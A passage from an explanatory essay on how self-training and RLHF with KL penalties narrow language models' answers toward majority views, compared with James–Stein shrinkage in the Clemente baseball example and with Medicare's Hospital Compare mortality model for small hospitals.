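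Sharpening, in their theory, trains the model toward responses that score well on a "self-reward" computed from the model alone. The self-reward they analyse most is the log-probability of the whole response under the prior. One way to train on it is to draw many responses to each question, keep the most probable and fine-tune on those. Another is reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. Putting ln π₀(y) in place of the reward in the earlier formula gives

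π*(y) ∝ π₀(y) · exp(ln π₀(y) / λ) = π₀(y)^(1 + 1/λ).

At λ = 1, this squares the prior probabilities, and the probability of the 10 percent answer falls to 1.2 percent. At λ = 0.5, it cubes them, and the probability falls to 0.14 percent. However large λ is, the probability ends up below 10 percent. The exponent plays the same role as β in coherence sampling, so λ = 0.25 corresponds to β = 5. The KL penalty only limits how far the reward shifts probability toward answers that were already more likely under the prior.

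This also makes the minority answer harder to recover by sampling repeatedly. The chance that 50 samples include it at least once falls from 99.5 percent before training to less than 7 percent after cubing.

But the formula applies to each prompt separately. Suppose a model answers "no" 95 percent of the time when asked to answer as an opponent of a policy. Cubing raises that to 99.99 percent. So in theory, sharpening narrows the spread of default answers but strengthens the minority view when a prompt asks for it. If the model lost the ability to express that view, the cause would have to be something else, such as the effect of training on other prompts.

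### Answers that the prior rates low

A complete response can have a low probability even when the answer it reaches has a high one. Suppose 90 different derivations lead to the majority answer to a maths problem, each with a probability of 1 percent, while one standard derivation leads to the minority answer with a probability of 10 percent. Cubing the probabilities of the complete texts and rescaling them to sum to 1 gives the minority answer 92 percent. A majority vote adds up the derivations for each answer, so it picks the majority answer. The sauces example works the same way, with linked opinions in place of derivations.

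If a rare answer has no such advantage, sharpening works against it. Huang and colleagues prove that the number of samples needed for sharpening grows as the model's top response becomes less probable. If that response has a probability of one in a thousand, a sampling method needs on the order of a thousand tries to find it. They also show that deliberate exploration can reduce this number for some kinds of model. But exploration still searches for the response the model rates highest, so it doesn't help a true answer that the model rates below a false one.

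Sharpening thus improves accuracy only where more probable responses are more likely to be correct, which is usually the case on ordinary benchmarks. Huang and colleagues tested several small and mid-sized models on maths, logic and science questions. For every model and task, correct responses tended to have higher probabilities than incorrect ones, and choosing the most probable of 50 responses beat choosing one at random. It did not always beat greedy decoding, in which the model takes the likeliest next piece of text at each step. Drawing more samples sometimes lowered accuracy, either because the model was too weak to judge its own answers or because the most probable responses were short ones that skipped the reasoning.

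The researchers then fine-tuned two models on the models' own most probable responses, in four combinations of model and task. Accuracy rose by 2 to 19 percent relative to greedy decoding. These figures are favourable because the researchers chose combinations that already looked promising and reported the best point in each training run. They are also averages, so they may not hold for rare correct beliefs, which are exceptions to the pattern that produces the gains.

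Sharpening can substantially improve a model's answers without any training. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) describes a method that aims to sample whole responses from a base model in proportion to a power of their probability. On reasoning tasks, its single answers were about as good as those of a model trained with reinforcement learning, and sometimes better. But *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test Time Sharpening LLMs* (2026) finds that this sampler and two later ones are largely insensitive to the power chosen. It concludes that they work as a search guided by likelihood, and that the gains don't come from the power distribution itself. If so, the calculations above show the direction in which such methods shift a minority answer's probability, but are a poor guide to the size of the drop.

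### Preference collapse

The formula for the KL-penalised optimum also predicts a loss of minority views in ordinary post-training, where the reward comes from people. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters compare pairs of answers, and developers train a reward model to predict their choices. Under the standard Bradley–Terry model, an answer preferred by a share p of raters has a reward ln[p / (1 − p)] higher than the alternative. If 60 percent prefer answer A and 40 percent prefer B, A's reward is higher by ln 1.5, or about 0.41.

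The prior in RLHF is usually the reference model, which developers have already fine-tuned on sample answers. If it gives A and B equal probability, the optimum favours A by odds of 1.5^(1/λ). At λ = 1, this reproduces the raters' 60/40 split. At λ = 0.1, the odds are 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1, which is a 98/2 split. The table shows the majority answer's share when raters split 60/40 and for two other rater splits.

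| Raters' split | λ = 1 | λ = 0.1 | λ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51/49 | 51% | 60% | 98% |
| 60/40 | 60% | 98% | almost 100% |
| 80/20 | 80% | 99.9999% | almost 100% |

*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) reports that developers typically choose penalty weights between 0.01 and 0.1. In that range, the theory predicts that modest majorities become nearly unanimous.

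Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, call the extreme form of this "preference collapse", in which minority preferences almost disappear from the model's output. They show that it can happen even when the reward model captures the raters' preferences perfectly. They attribute most of the problem to the reference model, which distorts the result even at λ = 1 unless it starts out evenly balanced. For example, if 60 percent of raters prefer an answer to which the reference model assigns a probability of only 10 percent, the optimal model at λ = 1 assigns it 14 percent.

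Xiao and colleagues drew pairs of responses to the same prompt and found that reference models often gave one response nearly all of the pair's combined probability. They suspect that length explains much of this imbalance, because every additional word lowers a text's probability. A short response can therefore be far more probable than a long one that makes the same point, so these figures are weak evidence of how the models treat opposing opinions.

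The reward can also favor answers that are already likely under the prior. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes "typicality bias", the tendency of human raters to prefer familiar text. Suppose familiarity adds 0.1 · ln π₀(y) to the reward. At λ = 0.1, this squares the prior, which cuts an answer's probability from 10 percent to 1.2 percent even when raters have no other preference. Training on human judgements can therefore sharpen the prior much as self-training does.

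GX-Chen and colleagues find that KL-penalised reinforcement learning tends toward a single kind of answer under common settings. With a penalty weight of λ = 0.001, if two answers start out equally probable and their rewards differ by 0.1, training makes the better one 2.6 × 10⁴³ times as likely as the other. A stronger penalty or more evenly matched rewards can preserve several answers.

Real training can lose answers that the formula would keep. GX-Chen and colleagues rewarded a small model equally for producing "1" or "2". The optimum preserves the original ratio between the two, but with an ordinary KL penalty, every run except one collapsed onto a single number, usually "1", which the model had favoured from the start. A likely reason is that chance streaks of one answer in the samples raise its probability, and a weak penalty does little to lower it again.

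Researchers disagree about whether the penalty causes the collapse. Slocum and colleagues attribute it to the penalty. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes it to reward maximisation, which the penalty merely opposes. The second account fits the simplest case better, since Xiao and colleagues show that without any penalty, a 51/49 preference becomes 100/0. But Slocum and colleagues identify a real problem in how the penalty works, which becomes visible when one splits it in two:

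−KL(π ‖ π₀) = entropy of π + average of ln π₀(y) over the model's answers

Entropy measures how spread out the answers are, so the first term rewards variety. The second term rewards answers that the prior considers likely, exactly as Huang and colleagues' self-reward does. Anchoring weights the two terms equally. Putting more weight on the second term sharpens the prior, while putting more on entropy flattens it. Doubling the weight on entropy, with equal rewards, turns a 90/10 prior into 75/25.

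### Proposed corrections

Slocum and colleagues propose Soft Preference Learning, which gives the entropy term and the prior term separate weights. If the entropy weight is 1 and the reference model is balanced, a 60/40 preference stays at 60/40, even when the weight on the prior is small. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model this way and got more varied text, with less loss of quality than from the usual remedy of making each word choice more random. The model also solved more hard maths problems when it had many attempts.

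The best results came from settings between standard training and full proportionality. Too much weight on entropy lowered quality. Slocum and colleagues suggest that noise is one reason. Raters disagreed on 37 percent of comparisons in their data, and much of that disagreement may be random error. Favouring the majority removes such errors, as a vote does. On a contested question of values, a representative model should preserve the disagreement, but the training data do not distinguish it from random error.

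Xiao and colleagues replaced the KL penalty with an entropy bonus, so that the optimum matches the reward model's preferences exactly. This change alone badly damaged the text. One small model's perplexity (a measure of how improbable its text is) was 2,344, compared with about 7 under standard training. They therefore applied the bonus only to responses that had a high enough probability under the reference model, and kept the KL penalty for the rest.

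This conditional version reduced the gap between the model's preferences and the reward model's from 2.23 to 1.57, or 29 percent, on Llama-2-7B, and by about 41 percent on the smaller OPT-1.3B. On Llama-2-7B, the improvement was only 13 percent at a penalty weight of 0.1, which is closer to common practice. The outputs matched the preferences better, but perplexity rose slightly in the main comparisons and entropy fell, so the outputs became less varied overall. The threshold is also a problem for rare views, because a response is anchored again if the reference model assigns it too low a probability.

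GX-Chen and colleagues change the reward instead. Their method, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation, gives the rarer responses above a reward threshold a bonus that exactly offsets their lower prior probability. If both answers in the 90/10 example are good, the minority answer gets an extra 1.1 at λ = 0.5, and the optimum becomes 50/50. In the test with "1" and "2", many runs learned to give both numbers about equally often. On open-ended creative prompts, the average number of distinct kinds of response rose from 3.9 under a comparable standard method to between 4.1 and 4.6, and scores from a separate reward model also rose. But by one measure, the responses still varied less in meaning than the original model's.

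*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* proposes dividing each answer's reward by the model's current probability of giving it. A reward of 1 then becomes 10 if the model gives that answer 10 percent of the time, but only 1.1 if the model gives it 90 percent of the time. In theory, the model learns to give each answer with a probability proportional to its original reward.

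Another approach changes the prompt instead of the training. Earlier work reviewed in *Sample What You Say* (2026) found that instruction-tuned models often give the same answer every time when prompted to draw at random from a distribution, even though they can describe the distribution correctly. "Verbalized sampling" uses this ability by prompting the model for several candidate answers with their probabilities and then drawing from the list. It can recover views that have disappeared from the default answers, if the model can still produce them.

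Corrections that adjust the reward can help a good minority answer only if the original reward gives it some credit. Under a majority-vote reward, a rare correct answer gets zero, so it misses the threshold for GX-Chen and colleagues' bonus, and dividing its reward by its small probability still gives zero. An entropy bonus doesn't depend on the answer's reward, but it raises the probability of rare false answers along with rare true ones.

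## In theory, why shrinkage helps on average and can fail the exceptional case

Shrinkage, a statistical method that moves the estimate for one case toward the average of many, can improve accuracy on average while making it worse for unusual cases. In work published in 1956 and 1961, Charles Stein and Willard James proved that shrinkage lowers the expected total error when someone estimates several quantities at once, even if the quantities are unrelated. The worry about self-training looks similar, namely that a prior formed from many people's writing overrides the uncommon answer. The comparison is useful but inexact in several ways.

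### Learning a prior from parallel cases

A Bayesian estimate combines the evidence about one case with a prior, which is what one expected before seeing that evidence. Finding the prior is usually the hard part. When there are many parallel cases, empirical Bayes can estimate it from the data. Efron (2010), in *The Future of Indirect Evidence*, describes this as combining direct evidence about the case itself with indirect evidence from the others.

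The standard example comes from *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and Its Generalizations* (Efron and Morris, 1975). The task was to predict the batting averages of 18 major-league baseball players for the rest of the 1970 season, based on 45 times at bat for each player early in the season. A batting average is the share of these attempts that produce a hit, so .400 means 40 percent. The players' early averages ran from .156 to .400, with a mean of .265.

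An empirical Bayes estimate takes four steps:

1. Work out how much luck alone would spread the averages. For a player who gets a hit 26.5 percent of the time, the average over 45 attempts has a standard deviation of about .066.
2. Measure the actual spread. The standard deviation of the 18 averages is about .070, so luck could account for most of the differences between players.
3. Estimate the prior. Its centre is .265, and it must be narrow, because little of the spread is left for differences in skill.
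4. Move each player's average toward .265, and move it further the larger the part that luck plays.

For a normal prior (the usual bell curve) and normally distributed luck, the last step has a simple formula:

estimate = M + w · (x − M), with w = A / (A + σ²)

Here x is the player's own average, M the group mean, A the variance of true skill and σ² the variance due to luck. If A and σ² are equal, w is one half. In the baseball data w is about 0.21, so each player's estimate keeps about a fifth of the distance between his own average and the group mean.

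### The James–Stein result

The formula above seems to depend on skill following a bell curve. James and Stein's theorem needs no such assumption. It holds for any fixed set of true values, provided that:

- there are at least three of them (k ≥ 3);
- each has one measurement, with independent, normally distributed error;
- the errors all have the same known variance;
- the aim is to minimise the expected sum of the squared errors.

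Under these conditions, shrinking all the measurements toward guesses chosen in advance always gives a lower expected total than using the measurements as they stand. Shrinking toward the measurements' own mean takes at least four values. With the variance of the error scaled to 1, that version is

estimateᵢ = M + (1 − (k − 3)/V) · (xᵢ − M), where V = Σ(xᵢ − M)².

The amount of shrinkage depends on V, which is large when the measurements are far apart. Shrinkage then hardly moves them, but it moves them most of the way to the mean when they are about as close together as chance alone would put them.

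Shrinkage helps more when the guesses are more accurate. For 18 quantities, the raw measurements have an expected total squared error of 18. If all the guesses are exactly right, shrinkage reduces this to 2. If each guess is off by one standard deviation of the measurement error, a bound from Efron and Morris puts the total below 10.5. If each is off by ten standard deviations, the bound is 17.9, so the improvement could be tiny.

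Vassend, Sober and Fitelson, in *The Philosophical Significance of Stein's Paradox*, stress how strange this is. Adding the share of foreign cars in Chicago to the 18 batting averages and shrinking all 19 numbers toward their common mean still lowers the expected total error. If 40 percent of the cars in a sample are foreign, the estimate moves down toward 27 percent. But someone who recorded the share of domestic cars would move 60 percent down toward 27 percent too, contradicting the first estimate. Both methods lower the expected total error, but only one can move the car estimate closer to the truth.

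The theorem does not guarantee a better estimate of any single quantity. Efron and Morris report that, with k quantities, the expected squared error of one shrunken estimate can be as much as k/4 times that of the raw measurement, or 4.5 times for 18 quantities.

### What happened to Clemente

On the transformed scale that Efron and Morris used to equalise the variances, the raw averages had a total squared error of 17.56 and the shrunken ones 5.01. Shrinkage improved the prediction for 15 of the 18 players.

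Roberto Clemente was one of the other three. Efron and Morris had deliberately included him because they knew from other seasons that he was an exceptional hitter. He had the highest early average, .400. The James–Stein estimate for him was .290, and he hit .346 over the rest of the season. Efron later used the term "Clemente problem" for the way low total error can hide poor estimates for genuinely unusual cases. In Efron's account, the estimate for Clemente relied too much on the results of less talented players.

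Yet the shrunken estimate for Clemente was barely worse than his raw average, missing by .056 rather than .054. Efron's version of the calculation, which skips the transformation, predicts .294 and misses by .052. All three predictions are poor. The real complaint is that a better method would have lowered Clemente's estimate by less.

A short calculation shows why the two errors were so close. If w and M are fixed, the expected squared error of a shrunken estimate, in units of σ², is

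w² + (1 − w)² · d²,

where d is the distance of the true value from the mean, in standard deviations of luck. The first term is what remains of the luck, and the second is the harm done by pulling the case away from its true value. The raw measurement always scores 1. With w = 0.21, shrinkage does better until d reaches about 1.24, which corresponds to a true batting average of about .347. Clemente's .346 was almost exactly at the point where shrinkage stops helping. A true .400 hitter would have lost heavily, with an expected squared error about 2.7 times that of the raw average.

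Some players whose early averages were far from the mean were exceptional, like Clemente, and others were just lucky or unlucky, but nobody could have told which from 45 attempts. Thurman Munson started at .178 and hit .316 afterwards. Shrinkage raised his estimate to .244, which nearly halved the error. Jay Johnstone started at .333 and then hit .222.

### Why every case moves by the same proportion

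A normal prior acts like a spring, pulling an estimate toward the mean with a force proportional to its distance from the mean. Normally distributed evidence pulls the estimate toward the measurement in the same way. The estimate therefore always settles the same fraction of the way from the mean to the measurement, however far apart they are. Each player's estimate ends up 79 percent closer to the mean than his measurement was, so the estimates for exceptional players move much further than those for average players.

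Pericchi and Perez (2026), in *Limiting the Shrinkage for the Exceptional by Objective Robust Bayesian Analysis*, point out that a wider normal prior does not solve the problem. It reduces shrinkage by the same proportion for every player, including ordinary players for whom strong shrinkage works well.

Shrinkage is proportionally larger for cases with less evidence. Efron and Morris also estimated rates of toxoplasmosis infection in 36 cities in El Salvador. One city's rate was 29 percent above the expected level but was based on very little data, and shrinkage reduced the excess to 3.5 percent. Another city's excess of 21 percent was based on much stronger evidence and fell only to 19 percent. A small group, which supplies the least evidence, therefore moves furthest toward the average, whether or not it is really typical.

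### Limiting the pull on exceptions

Efron and Morris had already proposed a remedy in 1971 and 1972, the limited-translation estimator. It uses the James–Stein estimate but limits how far it can move any case from its own measurement. In one version for the baseball data, the limit is 0.68 standard deviations of luck, whereas ordinary shrinkage had moved Clemente by 1.56. This version keeps 80 percent of shrinkage's reduction in average error, and it lowers the worst possible expected error for a single player from 4.60 to 1.52 times the expected error of the raw average.

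Ghosh, Papageorgiou and Forrester (2009), in *Multivariate limited translation hierarchical Bayes estimators*, extend the method to cases with several measurements each. A "relevance function" gives the group full weight for cases near the mean and less weight the further out a case is. The expected error of ordinary shrinkage grows without limit as a true value moves away from the mean, but under this method it levels off. For cases near the mean, this method has a slightly higher expected error than ordinary shrinkage.

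Pericchi and Perez instead use a heavy-tailed prior, which gives more probability to extreme values than a normal prior does. Under a double exponential prior, the pull toward the mean stops growing with distance. Under a Cauchy prior, which has even heavier tails, the pull fades with distance, so a measurement far enough from the mean barely moves. These priors shrink ordinary cases about as much as a normal prior does, or slightly more.

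The table compares the results for four players. The limited-translation column uses the version that keeps 80 percent of the saving.

| | First 45 attempts | Rest of season | James–Stein | Limited translation | Cauchy prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clemente | .400 | .346 | .290 | .351 | .314 |
| F. Robinson | .378 | .298 | .286 | .329 | .301 |
| Johnstone | .333 | .222 | .277 | .287 | .282 |
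| Munson | .178 | .316 | .244 | .218 | .238 |

Limited translation predicted Clemente's average almost perfectly but made the estimates for the other three worse than James–Stein had. Its total squared error was about 16 percent higher than James–Stein's. A milder cap, which keeps 90 percent of the saving, estimated Clemente's average at .334 and lowered the total error by about 10 percent. The Cauchy prior lowered it by 5 percent.

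Pericchi and Perez got their lowest total errors, 7 percent below James–Stein, from two fully Bayesian models that also estimate the prior's centre and width. One estimated Clemente's average at .309, but the one with the lowest total error put it at .291. A method can therefore reduce the total error without much improving the estimate for the best-known exception. The 80 percent prediction interval from the lowest-error model did include .346, while the intervals from the normal models did not.

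This is one data set of 18 players, and Pericchi and Perez knew how the season had ended. Two standard model-selection criteria that don't use that knowledge slightly favoured the normal priors. Differences of 5 or 7 percent on such a small sample are weak evidence that heavy tails are better in general, though the argument for heavy tails doesn't depend on these players.

With thousands of cases, we can estimate from the data how common exceptions are. Efron describes a study that compared the activity of 6,033 genes in men with and without prostate cancer and gave each gene a score z. If f is the density of all the scores, the best estimate of a gene's true effect is z + f′(z)/f(z), where f′ is the slope of the density. The formula reduces scores between −2 and 2 almost to zero but lowers the highest score by only 22 percent, from 5.29 to 4.11. Extreme scores are more common than luck would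 produce, so the estimated prior allows for real exceptions.

### Which other cases are relevant

All these methods require someone to choose the comparison group first. Clemente looks lucky next to 17 fairly ordinary hitters, but he would have looked much more normal among the best hitters of the previous few seasons, and the same arithmetic would have pulled his estimate toward a higher mean.

Efron shows how much this choice can matter with brain scans of six children with dyslexia and six without. A statistical test compared the two groups at 15,443 locations in the brain. Such a test sets a threshold for how large a difference must be to count, by comparing the number of large differences with the number expected by chance. The test found 281 locations when run on the front half of the brain alone, and none in the back half. It found only 198 when run on the whole brain, because the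 back half added many locations but few large differences, which raised the threshold for every location.

Efron doesn't claim the separate analysis was right. The division into halves was arbitrary, and most of the 281 locations came from the crest of a suspicious wave pattern in the data. The example shows that pooling can hide differences in one part of the data and splitting can exaggerate them.

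In *Rejoinder*, a reply to comments on the article, Efron (2010) imagines that the baseball table shows cure rates for 18 experimental drugs against a terrible disease. Shrinking the best drug's estimate from .400 to .294 then seems much less attractive. Total squared error weights equal errors on the best and worst drugs equally, although the error on the best drug could lead to far more deaths. Efron calls for a theory of how relevant group data are to individual estimates, and says that relying on direct evidence alone is "an unaffordable luxury" in large analyses.

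### Where the comparison with self-training holds

The comparison works best for pretraining. A base model that has seen few documents on a question relies on patterns from similar questions. In most countries, for example, the capital is also the largest city. A model that had read little about Australia would do well on average across countries by relying on this pattern, but it would wrongly name Sydney as Australia's capital. As with Clemente, the model would have too little evidence about Australia itself to outweigh the evidence from other countries.

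The same can happen with values. A survey can measure what the members of a small group believe, even when no fact settles whether they are right. If the corpus contains little text by the group, a model may estimate the group's opinions from those of larger groups. This could lower the average error over all groups but still misdescribe the most distinctive ones.

The James–Stein formula learns only a mean and a spread from the other players, but a pretrained model can also use specific links between facts, such as where Australia's parliament sits. Knowledge of Clemente's earlier seasons would have helped in the same way in the baseball example. And since a model learns from a very large number of cases, its prior need not resemble a bell curve. Like the estimate from the 6,033 genes, it could reflect how often surprising answers turn out to be true.

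### Where it breaks down

Empirical Bayes always gives some weight to a case's own data. Clemente's estimate was .290 rather than .265 because of his 18 hits. Self-training without labels, as in methods like ICM, adds no data about any question. In the theory of Qiu and colleagues, labels would be the equivalent of Clemente's hits.

In baseball, the extreme version of this is to predict .265 for everyone. In Pericchi and Perez's figures, the total squared error of that prediction was only 13 percent higher than that of James–Stein, while the raw averages' error was 250 percent higher. But predicting .265 missed Clemente by .081. A method that ignores all individual evidence can thus score nearly as well on average as one that uses it, and the average score shows little about the error for an exceptional player.

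That version is too harsh on self-training, because the prior already includes whatever evidence the corpus held on each question. A closer parallel is to shrink the finished estimates a second time. Clemente's estimate would fall from .290 to .270, even though he had not batted again. A consistent Bayesian who receives no new evidence changes nothing, which corresponds to sampling answer sets at β = 1. Setting β to 5 is roughly like counting the evidence behind the prior five times.

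Empirical Bayes also uses the data to estimate how far to shrink. If the 18 players had differed greatly in skill, their averages would have been further apart, V would have been larger and the formula would have moved them less. This is why the James–Stein guarantee holds whatever the true values are. Self-training without labels or other outside evidence has no measurements of the truth from which to estimate how far off the prior is, and researchers choose β themselves. If the true answers are improbable enough under the prior, Qiu and colleagues' accuracy guarantee no longer holds.

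A shrunken estimate is an average that lies between the case's own evidence and the group's, whereas coherence optimization selects the most probable set of answers. The average and the most probable value are the same for a bell curve, as in the baseball example, but they differ when opinion is split. If 60 percent of people want to spend $10 million on a project and 40 percent want to spend $20 million, the average is $14 million and the most common answer is $10 million. If the minority were only 10 percent, the average would fall to $11 million, but the most common answer would still be $10 million.

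Shrinkage moved Clemente's estimate closer to the other players' but still ranked him first. Most of the answers at issue in self-training can't be moved partway like this, because there is no midpoint between, for example, "stress causes ulcers" and "a bacterium causes ulcers". A search for the most coherent set of answers either keeps a rare answer whole or replaces it. We therefore can't use the baseball results to estimate how often self-training removes a rare answer, but they do show that estimates can be good on average and still include large individual errors.

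### One model for two groups

Ridge regression brings shrinkage into machine learning. It predicts a number from a weighted sum of features, and chooses the weights that minimise

average squared error + λ · (sum of the squared weights).

The penalty pulls the weights toward zero, as a normal prior centred on zero would. *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification* (Subramonian, Bell and colleagues, 2024) finds that a stronger penalty often does not hurt minorities more.

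They derive the expected error for each of two groups under a single model trained on both and under separate models, one trained on each group. Their measure divides the gap in error between the groups under the single model by the gap under the separate models. A ratio above 1 means sharing a model has widened the gap. This can happen even when the groups are the same size and the data contain no misleading correlations.

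In models with more parameters than training examples, a weaker penalty generally widened the gap further. In models with fewer parameters than examples, sharing usually narrowed the gap, and a weaker penalty narrowed it more. With a very strong penalty, the ratio was close to 1 in both. A ratio of 1 doesn't mean the model serves either group well, because a strong enough penalty pushes all the weights nearly to zero, and the shared and separate models then make the same poor predictions.

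In another setting, Subramonian and colleagues made one group nine times as large as the other and gave the smaller group extra features that never varied in the larger one. For some ratios of features to examples, the smaller group had the higher error however large the model became. The penalty was almost zero, so it can't be responsible for most of the difference in error. The groups share one set of weights, and the larger group has more influence on them. Self-training by fine-tuning also changes weights that all questions share, so removing a penalty toward the prior would not by itself protect rare answers.

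Sharing can also help the group with worse data. Subramonian and colleagues trained an image classifier on red and green handwritten digits after deliberately mislabelling 5 percent of the red digits and 25 percent of the green ones. Separate models for each colour did much worse on green digits than on red ones. A single model did about equally well on both, because the correct rule was the same for the two colours and the cleaner red labels helped the model learn it. As in Munson's case, the green digits' own data were misleading, and data from the other cases corrected the error.

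The theory covers linear models trained on labelled data and doesn't model self-training. Subramonian and colleagues also caution that some mechanisms could differ in nonlinear networks. Still, the theory suggests that the effect of pooling on a minority depends on whether the minority has noisier data but follows the same rule as everyone else, or follows a different rule. A language model's training text often doesn't show which is true.

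## The record of shrinking small groups toward the average in medicine

Hospitals that treat few heart attacks have noisy data, and their patients die more often. In 2007 Medicare, the US public health insurance programme for older people, introduced a new statistical model for Hospital Compare, a website where patients could look up a hospital's 30-day death rate for heart attacks. The model pulled the death rates of small hospitals almost all the way to the rate of a typical hospital. Researchers have since checked the results against hundreds of thousands of patient records.

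### Why Medicare shrank the rates

Most hospitals treat too few heart attacks for their own death rates to be very reliable. *National Patterns of Risk-Standardized Mortality and Readmission After Hospitalization* covers 4,564 hospitals from July 2009 to June 2012. Half of them had 40 heart-attack cases or fewer over that period, and a quarter had 10 or fewer. The national death rate was about 15 percent. A hospital with 10 patients and that same underlying rate would record no deaths about 20 percent of the time, and a rate of 30 percent or more about 18 percent of the time. In either case, luck alone would place it among the best or worst hospitals in the country in a ranking of raw rates.

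The model's remedy was a weighted average, as in the baseball example, of a hospital's observed death rate and the rate expected for the same patients at a typical hospital. Silber (2019), in *When Public Reporting Misleads the Public*, estimates that for the smallest fifth of hospitals, the observed rate had a weight of about 0.05 and the expected rate about 0.95. Even for very large hospitals, the observed rate's weight was generally below 0.5. The website reported the prediction divided by the expected rate and multiplied by the national death rate. The model adjusted for patients' age and illnesses but not for the hospital's size, staffing or equipment.

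Shrinkage makes the estimates more stable, but it doesn't supply the missing information. *Reproducibility of Hospital Rankings* compared Medicare's published heart-attack death rates for 2014–2017 with those for 2015–2018. Although the rates were already shrunken and the periods overlapped by two years, 45 percent of the 2,231 hospitals moved to a different quarter of the ranking.

### A discovery or an assumption

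Critics objected to the value that the Hospital Compare model shrank estimates toward. Earlier research had mostly found that patients do worse at hospitals that treat few similar cases. Harlan Krumholz, who led the model's development, co-wrote *Hospital volume and 30-day mortality for three common medical conditions* (Ross, Normand and colleagues, 2010), which found that mortality from heart attack, heart failure and pneumonia was lower at hospitals that treated more cases.

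In *The Hospital Compare mortality model and the volume-outcome relationship*, Silber, Rosenbaum and colleagues (2010) tested the model on 208,157 heart-attack patients at 3,629 hospitals. The model significantly underestimated deaths at small hospitals, and adding hospital volume improved its predictions. When they pooled the patients from the smallest fifth of hospitals, those patients had a 50 percent higher risk of death than patients at the largest fifth.

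George, Ročková and colleagues (2017), in *Mortality Rate Estimation and Standardization for Public Reporting*, ask whether the average quality attributed to each small hospital is "a discovery or an assumption", and conclude that it is a mistake. Three patients are too few to refute a prediction about one hospital, but researchers can add up the predictions for all small hospitals and compare the total with the actual number of deaths.

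George and colleagues did this with 377,615 patients at 4,289 hospitals. They fitted the models to two years of data and tested them on the next six months. The test period included 1,302 patients at the smallest fifth of hospitals, each of which had treated at most 23 Medicare heart-attack patients in three years. These patients were older and sicker than those at large hospitals, so the researchers matched each one with five similar patients at the largest fifth.

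| | Smallest fifth of hospitals | Largest fifth, similar patients | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed death rate | 28.3% | 19.8% | 8.5 points |
| Hospital Compare model | 23.1% | 21.6% | 1.5 points |
| Same model with volume added | 28.4% | 20.7% | 7.7 points |
| With volume, staffing and heart procedures | 29.6% | 21.0% | 8.6 points |

The Hospital Compare model missed most of the gap. It made small hospitals look safer than they were and large ones look more dangerous. Chance is unlikely to explain the 5-point underestimate at small hospitals, because the standard error of a death rate from 1,302 patients is only about 1.2 points.

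The matching could not adjust for illness that the records left out, and George and colleagues don't claim that low volume causes the extra deaths. These limits matter less for their check, which only compares the model's predictions with the recorded deaths.

Such a model can improve the estimate for each small hospital and still mislead about small hospitals as a group. Suppose 700 hospitals each treat 10 patients, and each has a true death rate of 30 percent, where a typical hospital would have 20 percent with the same patients. The raw rate of one such hospital has a typical error of 14.5 points. A shrunken rate that gives the raw rate a weight of 0.05 and the typical 20 percent a weight of 0.95 has a typical error of only 9.5 points. But the errors of the raw rates mostly cancel out across hospitals, so their average will be within a point or so of 30 percent. The shrunken rates are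 all too low and average 20.5 percent. Anyone who used them to decide whether to avoid small hospitals would conclude that the choice made almost no difference.

### Shrinking toward similar hospitals

The critics' repair keeps the shrinkage and changes the target. In the original model, each hospital has an effect on its patients' log-odds of death, and the model draws all of these effects from one bell curve with mean μ. George and colleagues let the mean depend on volume, meaning the number of Medicare heart-attack patients over three years:

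μ = γ₀ + γ₁ · log(volume + 1)

A small hospital's estimate then moves toward the average for hospitals of its size. The original model is the special case in which γ₁ is zero, meaning that volume makes no difference. The data gave an estimate for γ₁ of −0.106, with a 95 percent interval from −0.116 to −0.096. At that value, the odds of death for the same patient are about 50 percent higher at an average hospital with 10 cases than at an average hospital with 500.

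An expert panel commissioned by Medicare's administrators also recommended considering such "shrinkage targets". Glance, Thirukumaran and colleagues (2020), in *Improving The Accuracy Of Hospital Quality Ratings*, tested them on data from 115,084 patients who had an aortic valve replaced at 1,166 hospitals. At hospitals with fewer than 25 cases, patients died 1.90 times as often as their age and illnesses predicted. The standard method gave the median hospital in this group a ratio of 1.02, almost exactly average. When the target was based on hospital volume, the ratios were close to the observed 1.90.

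Glance and colleagues also converted the death rates into star ratings. The choice of target changed the rating of 29 percent of hospitals with fewer than 25 cases, but only 9 to 11 percent of the larger ones. Of 93 very small hospitals with three stars under the standard method, 56 dropped to one or two. They conclude that the standard method does not distort star ratings above 25 cases. The death rates are less reassuring, because at hospitals with 25 to 49 cases, patients died 1.37 times as often as expected, while the standard method's median was 0.98. The star ratings can still agree because Glance and colleagues assigned them separately under each method.

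The main objection is that the new target is unfair to a good small hospital, because it moves that hospital's estimated death rate up toward the rates of weaker peers. Silber replies that the new estimates are less biased on average, and that the old method reports small hospitals as average however good or bad they are. He suggests telling patients when a hospital is too small for a stable estimate, then reporting how similar hospitals perform. Glance and colleagues acknowledge that the true quality of a very small hospital may be unknowable, and that shrinkage targets do not reduce this uncertainty.

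The objection has some force. According to Silber, the Hospital Compare model identified 30 of 4,396 hospitals as having unusually high mortality, while a model that included hospital characteristics identified 1,028. For hospitals with few patients, that classification must rest mostly on other hospitals' records.

Volume may also be the wrong characteristic to use. In English data, *Do small hospitals have lower quality* found that heart-attack mortality was 1.5 to 1.7 percentage points lower at hospitals with more than 550 beds than at those with fewer than 400, but no significant link between size and deaths from stroke or hip fracture. A target based on size would help with heart attacks but might not help with stroke or hip fracture. *Hospital procedure volume should not be used as a measure of surgical quality* disputes the use of volume for four major operations.

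Medicare now withholds the least reliable results from its website. According to CMS's *Public Reporting Preview Help Guide* (2026), which covers the July 2026 release, hospitals with fewer than 25 eligible cases get a notice that the number is too small to judge their performance, though their data still enter the calculation. Glance and colleagues, writing when the same cutoff already applied, call this omission a blind spot because these hospitals have the worst outcomes as a group. But it also keeps patients from seeing the most misleading numbers. All of the small hospitals in George and colleagues' matched comparison would fall below the cutoff. The guide does not state whether the model now accounts for volume at the remaining hospitals.

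### When a drug fails in one subgroup

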